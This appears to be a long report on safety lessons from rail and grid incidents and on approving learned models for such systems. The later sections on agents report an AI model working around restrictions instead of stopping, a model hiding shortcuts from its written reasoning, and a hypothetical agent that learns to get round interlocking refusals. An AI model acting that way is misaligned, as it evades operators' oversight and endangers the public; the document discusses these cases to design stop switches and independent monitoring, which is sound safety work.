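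Running on sight might not have prevented this collision. Railway Gazette pointed out that the other train was travelling at full speed. Two trains approaching each other at 40 km/h and 100 km/h need about 775 m in total to stop, and these trains met on a curve. But the slower train would have taken longer to reach the danger, giving the signaller more time to notice his mistake.

BEU also suggested disabling the substitute signal whenever a train has permission to come the other way, which would have blocked both of the signaller's commands. Railway Gazette warned of a vicious circle of complexity and cost, since an override with its own interlocking can also fail and may then need its own override. The extra check seems worth having for head-on collisions, because the interlocking already has the information for it. The check would fail mainly when the direction lock was faulty, and a slower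 written procedure could cover those cases.

### Restarting after an automatic stop

The German investigation report *Train collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station on 14/02/2022* (2025) describes a similar problem on board a train. A driver near Munich passed a red signal, and train protection stopped the train within the safe distance. The driver then cancelled the stop and drove on into a section where another train was standing. The collision killed one person and severely injured ten.

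The rules required the driver to call the signaller before moving, but he did not. Train protection had already stopped the train shortly before, on the approach to the station, and he had cancelled that stop without calling. The investigators think he probably mistook the second stop for a repeat of the first and did not realise that he had passed a red signal.

In 2015, the investigators had recommended studying a technical change that would make drivers contact the signaller first. Industry associations argued that a newer system would eventually replace this type of train protection, and railways relied on training instead. After the collision, the investigators recommended a built-in pause that would give drivers time to think. The pause would not force drivers to call the signaller, but skipping the call would no longer save them time. In February 2025, the rail authority decided to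 try non-technical measures first and consider technical ones if those did not work well enough.

### Wootton Bassett, March 2015

On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire and stopped 550 m beyond it, across the tracks. Another passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds earlier. Nobody was hurt. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) explains why train protection did not stop the charter train.

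The locomotive had two safety systems. One sounds a horn before a caution signal or a speed restriction, and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a button within 2.7 seconds. The other, called TPWS, brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. As the train neared a temporary speed restriction, the horn sounded and the driver took 4.1 seconds to respond, probably because he had his head out of the window to see past the smoke and steam, so the brakes came on. They would have stayed on for about a minute and stopped the train, and a heavy steam train takes a long time to get going again. So the fireman opened a valve that released them, as the driver expected him to.

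The valve also disabled TPWS, which neither man fully understood. Seconds later the driver missed a yellow signal. TPWS detected that the train was approaching the red signal at 53 mph, above the trigger speed of 45 mph, and commanded the brakes, but the command had no effect. According to RAIB, if TPWS had worked, the train would still have passed the red signal but would have stopped short of the other train's path.

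The initial warning could not have helped the crew, because the restriction was 85 mph and the train's maximum speed was 75 mph. People who keep getting stopped for reasons that don't apply to them learn to get around the equipment, and RAIB concluded that using the valve had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on this locomotive. Witnesses' estimates of how often crews used it ranged from nearly every journey to a few times in several years. Recordings existed for only three earlier days on the main line, and crews had used the valve in passenger service on two of them.

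Under the rules, the driver should have stopped at once and called the signaller, and crews could isolate the warning system only if it was defective or could not work on that stretch of line. Several checks should have exposed the habit. The valve needed a seal, but nobody recorded the seals' numbers, and most crew members said they had never seen one. The data recorder channel that logged the valve had not worked since at least April 2014, and the operator, West Coast Railways, did not routinely read the recordings anyway.

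RAIB's five recommendations covered West Coast Railways' safety culture, its data recorders and the risks of steam trains in general. Two letters from Britain's rail regulator, Stewart (2017) and Stewart (2018), list four of them as implemented. It is useful for the regulator to check that a company has new procedures, but West Coast Railways already had rules against what its crews were doing. Routinely reviewing the recordings would provide better evidence, because they show what crews do when nobody is watching.

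### August 2003

At Bad Aibling and Wootton Bassett, people overruled automation that was right. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators did not know they needed to step in. The blackout began in FirstEnergy's area of Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people.

NERC's analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, reports that FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working properly at 14:14 and that its computer staff did not know until 14:54, when a second server failed. At 15:05 a major line tripped, and the grid was then outside its safe operating limits. More lines tripped after that. The operators received no alarms, so they took no corrective action and did not warn their neighbours. When there are no alarms, the grid is normally healthy, and nothing on the screens showed that the alarm program had failed. When people from neighbouring companies phoned about problems, the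 operators weighed those calls against screens that seemed to show no problems.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a different problem in a second control room, at the regional coordinator MISO. MISO's state estimator ran automatically every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger to fix a data problem, fixed it, and forgot to switch the trigger back on. The override was sensible but lasted too long. If it had expired after half an hour, as the ETCS override does after a minute, the estimator would have resumed by itself, although it also had other data problems that afternoon.

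The Task Force concluded that late in the sequence, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customer load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody at FirstEnergy knew enough to give that order. The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, so that an operator who does know enough is less likely to hesitate.

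Since April 2018, NERC's standards have required control rooms in the United States to have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm program has failed. It took nearly fifteen years to turn this lesson into a specific requirement. The monitor's usefulness depends on what it checks. In a common design, the alarm program sends a signal every few seconds, and a separate device sounds a warning if the signals stop. But one part of a program can keep sending signals after another part has failed, much as the Cambrian screen kept displaying speed restrictions that no longer existed. A stronger test feeds in a fake fault every few minutes and checks that the alarm reaches the operator's screen.

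### Advice from a learned model

The same problems arise when a learned model advises control-room staff. Suppose the model makes one suggestion every five minutes and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong. An operator sees 96 suggestions in an eight-hour shift, so a dangerous one comes up about once in ten shifts. By then the operator has accepted hundreds of good ones, and checking each suggestion carefully looks like a waste of time, just as stopping for the horn did on the steam locomotive.

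One plausible way to reduce over-trust is to show operators several options instead of a single answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. The tool displays several ways to relieve an overloaded line, with evidence for and against each, so that operators have to compare them and cannot simply click "accept". It finds these options with an optimisation method, but a learned model's suggestions could be displayed in the same way. The paper presents this as a design and does not measure whether it helps operators catch more bad options.

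In simulator experiments published in the 2010s, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave professional air traffic controllers computer advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Without knowing it, the controllers sometimes got a replay of their own earlier solution and sometimes a colleague's different but safe one. They accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected some of them. So a high acceptance rate may mean that the advice resembles what the operator would have done anyway, and a rejection does not show that the advice was bad. This matters for learned agents because they may be most useful when they find a solution that staff would not have thought of.

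Evidence from grid and rail staff is still limited. The EU project AI4REALNET works with grid, rail and air traffic operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and methods for measuring operators' trust and workload. The report gives no results from tests with staff.

### Time to take over

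If an agent acts by itself and a person supervises it, the handover has to come early enough. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline. For a handover, the operator also needs time to understand the situation:

latest handover = deadline − time for the action to work − time to understand

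Suppose a line overloads at 12:00 and will disconnect automatically at 12:20. Changing a power station's output takes 8 minutes, so the operator must decide by 12:12. If the operator needs 7 minutes to work out what is happening and what the agent has already tried, the agent has to hand over by 12:05. If it tries its own fixes until 12:10, the operator won't be ready to decide until 12:17, which is too late to change the station's output before the line disconnects. When the deadline is only seconds away, there is no time for a handover, so the fallback has to be automatic.

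Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a proposal by Marot and others for an agent that warns operators in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. This would help with problems the agent recognises, but an agent that was confidently wrong would give no warning, and the operators would again assume that nothing was wrong. A separate program should therefore monitor the grid and alert the operator when, say, a line has been above its limit for two minutes, however confident the agent is.

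Operators also take longer to understand a situation as they lose practice. If an agent runs the grid 99 percent of the time, an operator who works 1,700 hours a year gets 17 hours of practice, and the agent will probably hand over the hardest cases. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for railways, in which a program reschedules trains and supervisors only adjust its settings. Those supervisors would seldom reschedule a train themselves. Regular manual shifts would maintain their skills, though schedules would be somewhat worse during those shifts, and simulators can let them practice for rare emergencies.

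Boredom can cause accidents long before operators lose their skills. Pachl says nearly all the recent German accidents caused by signallers' errors happened at small, quiet posts, and attributes this to too little work. He gives no accident rates, and small posts may also have older equipment, as Bad Aibling did. But his remedy, control centres where staff have enough to do, would also suit people who supervise agents. One person could watch several areas, as long as two areas are unlikely to need attention at once.

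### Where to put the stop button

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which is a good reason to put an agent's stop function out of the agent's reach. The switch should cut the connection between the agent and the equipment at a point the agent can't access, because a message asking the agent to stop would not be enough. It should also work even if the agent's computer has crashed. On a grid, the switch also has to start the fallback.

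Staff need to know exactly what the switch turns off. The valve at Wootton Bassett belonged to the warning system, and its users did not realise that it also disabled TPWS. If a switch that stops an agent also cuts off the guard or the alarms, operators lose that protection just as they take over. A full rehearsal would reveal this and show how long the takeover lasts in practice.

An agent that requests train routes should not have access to signallers' overrides. If it were rewarded for punctuality and could operate the substitute signal, it would find in training that the signal always gets a waiting train moving and that collisions are extremely rare. It might then learn to treat the interlocking's refusals as delays to get around. When the interlocking refuses a request, the agent can try another route or wait, but only a person should be able to send the train past the red signal.

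## Changing approved software and investigating its failures

An approval covers one version of a program in one configuration. Signalling and control-room software can stay in service for decades, and in that time its suppliers fix mistakes, close security holes and adapt it to new equipment. For each new version, someone has to decide how serious the change is, what to test again and who must agree to it. Railways and grids do this differently:

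| | EU railways | US train protection | North American grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the formal procedure | The company judges the change significant | The change modifies a safety-critical element | The change departs from the recorded configuration |
| Who reviews it from outside | An independent assessment body | The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), within 45 days | Nobody beforehand, though auditors may check the records later |
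| What the company has to show | Every identified hazard is under control | The system is at least as safe as before | The required security controls still work |

### Classing, testing and undoing a change

Two of the EU's six criteria for a significant change matter especially for software already in service. One is whether the company could undo the change, and the other is the combined effect of its recent minor changes. Suppose a supplier moves an obstacle detector's camera in one release, shortens the alarm delay in the next and raises the permitted speed in a third. Each change may look minor, but together they could produce a detector quite unlike the one the assessor examined. The European Commission's rules also allow the company to disagree with parts of the assessor's report if it records why, and the company itself declares in writing that the risks are acceptable.

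The US rules leave less room for judgement about which changes need approval. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a railroad must file a request before it modifies any safety-critical element of its train protection. The request must summarise the changes, explain how the railroad has dealt with new hazards, and include the supplier's release notes and a qualified representative's statement that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The 45-day limit dates from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2021), a rule meant to stop the approval process from holding back improvements. Railroads with the same type of system can apply together. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Florida and Florida East Coast Railway's Joint Request* (2026), for example, two railroads asked to install one software update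 on their locomotives.

Engineers then repeat earlier tests to check that the update has not broken anything. The US rules require these tests to cover "all scenarios which are affected by the change made", in normal operation and in fallback. Someone therefore has to identify those scenarios, and the Australian dispatch error of August 2022 showed that this can go badly wrong. Network Rail's *SSI Data Assurance* (2013), a set of lessons about computerised interlockings, warns against testing complex areas only from the design office's "difference lists". It says the designer should explicitly list every area that needs retesting. It also warns that a tester who has worked with the designers through several rounds may no longer be independent.

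On the grid, the main rules on software changes are about cybersecurity. NERC's *CIP-010-5* applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and generator owners, among others. Johnson (2026), in *2025-06 Project Update*, described it as the current version in May, when NERC was already drafting the next one. The details below come from guides to the standard, some of which cover the previous version:

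- The company records the configuration of each important system, then tests and approves changes before making them. It must detect unauthorised changes within 35 days, according to Serviceaide's *NERC CIP Regulatory Change Management for Utilities*.
- For some kinds of software, it checks who supplied the file and that nobody has altered it, where a method exists (Ferris (2025), in *CIP-010-4 R1*).
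- It keeps evidence that testing did not weaken the security controls. If it tested on the live system, it also has to show how it limited the harm, according to *GCR_Workbook_Digital*, a list of evidence for such reviews.

These rules help ensure that a control room runs the software its operator meant to install, but a state estimator could comply with all of them and still calculate the wrong voltages.

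Temporary changes need the same control as permanent ones. In August 2017, a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph because a set of points was in the wrong position. RAIB's *Report 19/2018 Waterloo* (2018) traced this to uncontrolled wiring that someone had added to get around a problem while testing changes to the signalling.

### The Tsuen Wan line, March 2019

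MTR, Hong Kong's metro operator, was replacing the signalling on seven lines. It tested the new system on the Tsuen Wan line at night, outside passenger hours, with the existing signalling isolated. This kept the existing signalling ready for the next day's passengers but did not protect the people on the test trains.

The new system relied on zone controllers, computers that track the trains in an area and set how far each one may go. Suppliers usually install two, with the second holding an up-to-date copy of the first one's data. MTR had a strict availability target, so it asked for a third controller to take over if both failed. A complete copy of the data might have made the third fail for the same reason, so the designers left out six kinds of data. After taking over, the third controller had to rebuild the missing data from trackside readings and its own stored description of the line.

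One of the six was the list of conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers that only one train may occupy at a time. Engineers changed the software in July 2017, and a programming error in the new code prevented the third controller from running the routine that rebuilt this list. When that controller took over, it had no record of the conflict zone at the crossover outside Central station.

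On 18 March 2019, MTR had 34 trains on the line to rehearse the failure of the first two controllers. At 02:44, a train entering Central at 19 km/h hit another leaving at 31 km/h. The driver of the entering train pressed the emergency button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day.

*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that oversees rail safety, explains why nobody had found the error. The design and change documents listed some of the data that the third controller would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones, so a checker comparing the code with the documents had no requirement about conflict zones to check against. The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover the third controller, which was not part of its standard product. Nobody had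 fully simulated conflicting routes with the first two controllers out of action, either at the factory or on site.

That simulation would very probably have exposed the error. After the accident, investigators ran the same software version in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the two trains collided again. One of the simulators was a training platform that MTR already had.

The independent assessor, Arthur D. Little, had not found the error either, but it had seen that the development process was poor. It reported weaknesses in October 2018. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it said it did not believe the system fully met international standards and that the likelihood of unsafe incidents was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor's remit covered whether the system was safe for passengers, but not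 whether it was ready for test trains. EMSD's consultants found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission to run the exercises.

It is unclear whether more checking would have found the error. The extra checks that followed the assessor's first warnings missed it. A further software audit was due in February but was not finished in time. EMSD thought that audit might have found the error, but its consultants were less sure. The assessor's warnings are good evidence for judging software partly by how people developed it. But they could have prevented the collision only if someone had been responsible for stopping the tests in response.

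Tsang's *MTR Corp blames French contractor Thales* reports that MTR's own panel blamed the contractor, Thales, which it said had made three errors in a software change. EMSD agreed about the software but said MTR should not rely too much on its contractor. MTR then promised to extend the assessor's remit to test trains and to simulate more situations.

In a later case on another MTR line, engineers already knew about the fault. According to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*, Siemens and MTR treated it as temporarily resolved once they had identified a fix, although they had not yet installed it. The change request should have estimated the fault's probability and impact, which would have made staff report it to more senior people.

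The third controller is especially relevant to operators of learned agents because it was a fallback. If an agent fails and hands over to an older dispatch engine, that engine will also start from whatever data it has at that moment. Engineers therefore need to simulate the handover in many different grid states, as well as test the two programs separately.

### Why retraining is different

Retraining a neural network can change its output for almost any input, because the network uses most of its weights, the numbers learned in training, to process most inputs.

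In a toy example, the last step of an obstacle detector combines two measurements, each between 0 and 1. The first is how closely an object's shape resembles a person's, and the second is how strongly the object stands out from the background.

score = 0.6 × shape + 0.4 × contrast

The train brakes if the score is above 0.5. It has been braking for plastic bags in bright sunlight, so the developers retrain the network, which lowers the weight on contrast from 0.4 to 0.3.

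| Object | Shape | Contrast | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag in sunlight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54, brakes | 0.45, continues |
| Person in daylight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62, brakes | 0.57, brakes |
| Person at dusk | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.52, brakes | 0.495, continues |

The update fixes the false alarm, but the train no longer brakes for a person at dusk. Anyone can work this out in advance when the network has only two weights, but nobody can list the affected scenarios by inspecting a network with millions. The only safe way to interpret the US rule is therefore to retest every scenario.

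A new version can have a better average score than the old one and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. For example, if the old version made 100 mistakes on 10,000 test images and the new one makes 80, the new one may have corrected 50 old mistakes and introduced 30 new ones. An assessor should examine those 30 individually.

### Freezing, retesting or agreeing in advance

The simplest policy is to freeze the model. The frozen version has to include everything that affects the output, such as the camera, the software that prepares the images and the chip that runs the network. Rounding a network's weights to make it run faster on a smaller chip also creates a new version.

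However, a frozen model gets out of date. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect developers of driverless trains to keep updating their models as they find errors, as the surroundings change and as new laws require new tests. Railways traditionally update safety software at intervals of months or years, because reassessment takes so long. Zeller and colleagues, who work at Siemens, propose to automate as much of it as possible. MLOps is the software industry's term for running the development and operation of machine-learning models as one continuous process. Their safe version has these steps:

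1. Developers check the data, train the model and test it by itself.
2. They combine it with the other software and test the whole system in simulation.
3. They repeat the tests on the real computers with real sensors.
4. They test it on the track, first in shadow mode and then in control of the train.
5. An independent assessor reviews the updated safety case.
6. In service, monitoring software looks for situations that the training did not cover, and the train collects data for the next version.

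The safety case is a diagram in which the main claim branches into smaller claims, each linked to its evidence, so that developers can see which results to replace after retraining. Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. Simulations can run overnight, but the track tests and the assessor's judgement are much harder to speed up. The paper outlines a process that the project had not yet built or tried.

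Frequent retraining also makes it easier to pass a test by luck. Under the 3/p rule, a system that fails at exactly the unacceptable rate p has a 5 percent chance of passing. If developers test 20 such versions, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Doubling the length of each test, to 6/p, brings this back to about 5 percent. Assessors therefore need to know how many earlier versions failed. The problem is worse if developers reuse test data, because they can adjust the model to fit it.

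A third option is to agree on permitted changes in advance. US law has allowed this for medical devices since 2022. The rail rules are a possible starting point, since they already require a railroad to state whether a change was planned and included in its safety analysis. For an obstacle detector, the regulator might let the operator retrain the same network on new images from approved routes. Each version would have to pass tests that the developers have never seen and make no new dangerous mistakes on the old tests. A new camera or route would need separate approval.

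Such a plan controls how the developers retrain the model and what they test, but the model may still change in ways the tests do not cover. The plan therefore works best where a guard limits the harm. For example, retraining the driving software would not affect the part of the safety argument that rests on ETCS.

### Models that belong to a supplier

A grid operator might build an agent on a large language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could then change the model, its safety filters or the way it runs, and the operator might notice only when the agent behaved differently. The operator could also change the agent's behavior by rewriting its standing instructions or giving it a new tool, so the instructions and tools belong in the configuration record too.

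Under US rail rules, a railroad's contracts must provide for immediate notice of every upgrade or patch to safety-critical software, and a supplier that learns of a safety-critical failure must promptly tell every other railroad using the product. A contract for a model could include the same terms, but compliance would be harder to check if the model ran on someone else's computers, because the operator couldn't verify the file. The operator could send the model the same questions every day and compare the answers. This would catch large changes but could easily miss one that affects only a rare emergency.

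Suppliers also retire models, while grid and rail equipment often stays in use for decades. If a railroad got 90 days' notice and the change needed FRA approval, the review could take 45 days, leaving 45 to choose a replacement, retest the agent and write the request. Running a fixed copy of the model on the operator's own computers is safer. This could be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or one that the supplier has agreed to hand over. The operator then has to maintain it without depending on the supplier.

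### Reconstructing a decision

When a safety-critical part of a train protection system fails, US rules require the cause to be determined without undue delay. Investigators of the Hong Kong collision reproduced it, read the code, found the routine that had not run, and traced the error to a change in July 2017. How many of these steps could investigators carry out with a learned agent?

Investigators would first need the agent's exact inputs, and the French rail authority already expects developers to make a model's results reproducible. Dispatch inputs need little storage. If each decision uses 10,000 readings of 8 bytes each, a year of decisions made every five minutes takes up about 8 gigabytes. A full-HD colour camera taking ten pictures a second produces about 224 gigabytes an hour uncompressed. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce this, but it alters the pixels, and the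 network might respond differently to them. A recorder could instead hold the last ten minutes uncompressed, about 37 gigabytes, and save them after a collision or an emergency stop.

Investigators also need the same weights, software and type of chip, as well as anything the agent had stored from earlier decisions. Even the order of additions can matter. If a computer keeps only four digits, then

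(1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1,001

Real computers keep more digits, but chips that add many numbers at once may not always add them in the same order. A result very close to a limit can then fall on either side of it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the recorder has to save what the model produced.

With an exact replay, investigators can change one input at a time. If the detector finds the person once they brighten the picture, poor light was part of the cause. They can also run the recorded input through every archived version to find which update changed the answer, then look at what the developers did differently in that round of training. This would be the nearest equivalent to finding the July 2017 change, but there would be no faulty line of code to correct. The developers would have to retrain the detector and retest everything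 again.

Agents based on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but investigators have strong reason to be cautious about treating it as the explanation for what an agent did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reported that, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the behaviour had improved much more than it had.

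The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, because it may point investigators to an input they would otherwise overlook. They can then test that input's effect by replaying the decision without it. The main record should come from a separate device that the agent cannot alter, which logs every measurement the agent received, every command it sent and how the equipment responded.

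## Learned components before railway safety assessors

From January 2022 to March 2025, Siemens led the German safe.trAIn project, which built an obstacle detector for driverless regional trains and wrote a trial safety case for it. Three TÜV companies, which assess railway equipment commercially, took part, and two of them have published their verdicts. The partners wanted to find out whether the existing approval process could handle a function that depends on neural networks, and did not aim for a finished product or a complete safety case.

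### A target based on the driver

The detector had to recognise people on the track, and also objects heavy enough to endanger passengers, such as cars or fallen trees. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, explain how the project set its safety target. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the project did not use a failure rate per hour. It used the probability of failure on demand, which here means the share of dangerous obstacles that the detector misses:

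probability of failure on demand = 1 − obstacles detected / obstacles present

The project's risk analysis led to a target of 1 percent, which matches a 1993 estimate of how often train drivers make mistakes. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2. The hourly rate, however, depends on how often obstacles appear. If a train runs 6,000 hours a year and meets one obstacle in that time, a detector that misses 1 percent fails dangerously at a rate of

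0.01 / 6,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is in the railway band for SIL 1. If obstacles appear half as often, the rate falls into the band for SIL 2, although the detector is no better.

A target based on driver performance also requires a good measurement of that performance. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report that assuming one human error per thousand hours would lead to a comparatively strict target. But they also cite a finding that would support a looser one. Lahneche and colleagues found that only 30 percent of collisions are avoidable even in good visibility, because drivers have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. A driver can notice nearly every obstacle and still hit most of them, so a detector that matches drivers at noticing obstacles may not prevent many collisions.

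The target also doesn't cover false alarms. A detector that reported an obstacle in every picture would never miss one, but it would keep the train from moving. At ten pictures a second, a train running 6,000 hours a year takes 216 million pictures. If one picture in a million caused a false alarm and each alarm stopped the train, it would make 216 unnecessary emergency stops a year. Developers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms.

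By the 3/p rule, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support the 1 percent target. That is tiny compared with the billions of hours needed for the strictest railway functions. But one train would take more than 300 years to meet that many obstacles, so the developers had to stage or simulate them. The project ran three months over, partly because test data arrived late.

### Twenty-two concerns

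The safety argument started from a list of things that can go wrong with a learned model. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, name 22 of these "AI safety concerns" and argue that developers must show they have dealt with all of them. Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for 17.

| Concerns | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong labels, biased data, unrepresentative data, bad division into training and test data | Measurements of data quality, some of which experts have to interpret |
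| Over- or underfitting, lack of robustness, lack of explainability | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, explanation methods |
| Poorly planned performance requirements, poor documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poorly understood data, poor design choices | Reviews and documents |
| Hardware problems, integration problems, problems with operational data | Tests on the real computer, ordinary software practice, test tracks or shadow running |
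| Badly specified operational design domain, too little transparency | A defined process for specifying the domain, records and a user manual |
| Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant |

Concept drift is change over time in the things the model must recognise. Zeller and Schnitzer set it aside because humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for people, but new kinds of vehicle appear on level crossings.

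Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how a concern becomes a requirement that an assessor can check. Their example is the track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera picture belong to the track. It learns from pictures in which people have already marked the track, and one person may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed. The concern "inaccurate data labels" therefore leads to requirements like these, each with a yes-or-no answer:

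- The people who label pictures have passed a test on the guidelines.
- An inspector has checked more than a set percentage of the labels.
- The developers have trained the same network on accurate labels and on deliberately damaged ones, and the difference in performance is below a set limit.

They measure performance by dividing the number of pixels that both the network and the correct label mark as track by the number that at least one of them marks. If the network marks 1,000 pixels, the label marks 1,100 and they share 900, the score is 900 / 1,200, or 0.75. Suppose the average score is 0.90 with accurate labels and 0.87 with damaged ones. The difference is 0.03, so the network passes if the limit is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.02.

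The method does not determine which limit is right. Schnitzer and colleagues leave that to a team of AI, safety and railway experts, and warn that fixed thresholds for one component can give false confidence in the whole system. The yes-or-no answers make an assessor's work easier, but much of the judgement is now in choosing the limits.

### Four concerns without an answer

The project tried but could not resolve the concern about the gap between synthetic and real data. Simulators can produce pictures that nobody could safely stage, such as a child running in front of a train. Schnitzer and colleagues proposed checking that the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic pictures, and that its neurons respond to both in similar patterns. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show that the gap was harmless, and they know of no publication that has. The most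 useful comparison would need real pictures of the rare events, which developers lack.

The project made some progress on corner cases, which are rare and awkward situations within the permitted conditions. Developers need a way to find them in advance, and a monitor that detects when a picture is unlike anything in the training data. April 2025 slides on the project, whose partners included Fraunhofer IKS, show such a monitor correctly flagging a shopping cart and a signal box that were not on its list of known objects. These few successes do not establish how often the monitor would miss something.

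According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the project did not address uncertainty, meaning how far the system's outputs can be trusted. The slides do mention partly implemented uncertainty calculations in the software that combines the sensor data, so the missing part may be evidence that these calculations work. Zeller and Schnitzer say that methods exist for data drift, such as a gradual change in the pictures as a camera ages, but that nobody had applied them to this train.

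### The assessors' verdicts

*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025) reports TÜV Rheinland's verdict that, in the first tests, the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the system also fell short of the required range of 600 m. With the braking figures used earlier for ETCS, a train can stop within 600 m from speeds up to about 95 km/h, so even the required range would be too short for a train at 160 km/h.

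Röhrig also found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The developers had not justified their thresholds well enough, and it was unclear whether there were enough tests and whether they were representative enough. Some of the evidence was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. Röhrig objected that their meaning depends heavily on the viewer. Zeller and Schnitzer's count of 17 concerns that existing methods can handle is therefore probably too high, because it includes explainability.

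Explanation methods can still expose problems. The project's slides describe a test of whether a network's "obstacle" category had learned the concepts of a vehicle and a human on the rails. Both concepts got identical scores, which suggested that the network was responding to something the pictures had in common. If it was responding to the track around the obstacle, it could give right answers in tests for the wrong reason. Developers can investigate a result like this, but a reassuring explanation is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

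Nobody in the project examined whether the training tools were reliable enough. TÜV NORD considers this check much more important than in conventional development, because the tools produce the network's behaviour and it is harder to notice when a tool fault has damaged the result.

The assessors also had doubts about how the system combined its detectors. Meller and colleagues describe an architecture with cameras, laser scanners, and separate detection paths with and without AI. Röhrig says that the project considered such dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved performance. If two detectors each miss 10 percent of obstacles independently, they both miss only 1 percent. But if bushes hide 5 percent of obstacles from both, the pair misses at least 5 percent.

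Both assessors nevertheless think the method could work if developers carried it out more thoroughly. They also say that assessing a learned component depends much more on the assessor's own expertise than assessing conventional software, which consists largely of checking it against rules. Assessors could then reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which would make it harder for one country to accept another's assessment. Röhrig adds that the project's approach does not transfer easily to other applications.

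### Approving a detector with known faults

Under EN 50129, one section of the technical report in a safety case must show that the system works correctly, and the next deals with the effects of faults. Between them, the project added a "section 2½" for dangerous errors that the developers found in tests but could not correct, often because changing the training would cause unwanted side effects.

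Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, had already asked whether a railway may put a safety system into service knowing that certain inputs produce wrong answers. They concluded that the railway would probably have to tolerate some errors and limit how often they occur. If approval required a perfect record, a single error during trial operation could end a project.

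Suppose a detector faces 1,000 staged obstacles, 50 of them at dusk, and misses eight, all at dusk. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 percent, which appears to meet the target. But it misses 16 percent of obstacles at dusk. If a fifth of real encounters happen at dusk, it will miss

0.2 × 16% = 3.2%

of obstacles in service, more than three times the target. The railway could ban driverless running at dusk, which is easy to enforce with a clock, or add a thermal camera and repeat the tests. If the detector instead missed people who were crouching, no such ban would be possible, because the train would have to detect the person before it could know that the ban applied. Accepting a known fault is easier to defend when the railway can recognise the conditions that trigger it.

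### The French authority's four requirements

In an October 2023 note, the regulator EPSF set four requirements for models used for perception or to advise a person, and listed questions it could not yet answer. It left models that make the safety decision themselves, which are the closest to learned agents, for later study.

| Requirement | One of the open questions |
| --- | --- |
| The developer can demonstrate an accuracy level for each output in the stated conditions | Must the developer prove that training found the best possible settings? |
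| Someone monitors whether the accuracy lasts | Should the certificate come up for periodic review? |
| Investigators can reproduce what the model did | Should the recorder store raw sensor data or processed data? |
| People have the skills and tools to examine the outputs critically | Can the model reliably recognise that it is outside its normal conditions? |

EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be useful. By this definition, a detector that reports a person after the last possible braking point has failed, even though it would score well in a simple count of detected obstacles.

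The note traces wrong outputs to three causes. The network's design may be too limited for the task, the training data may leave out real situations, or the training may have settled on poor parameter values. A test score combines the effects of all three, so it shows an assessor how often the model fails but not whether the developers need a different network, more data or another round of training.

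Accuracy can also fall when the model hasn't changed. EPSF's examples are an ageing sensor, a windscreen of a different colour and a new type of signal gantry. A workshop that replaces a windscreen could therefore alter a safety function without knowing it.

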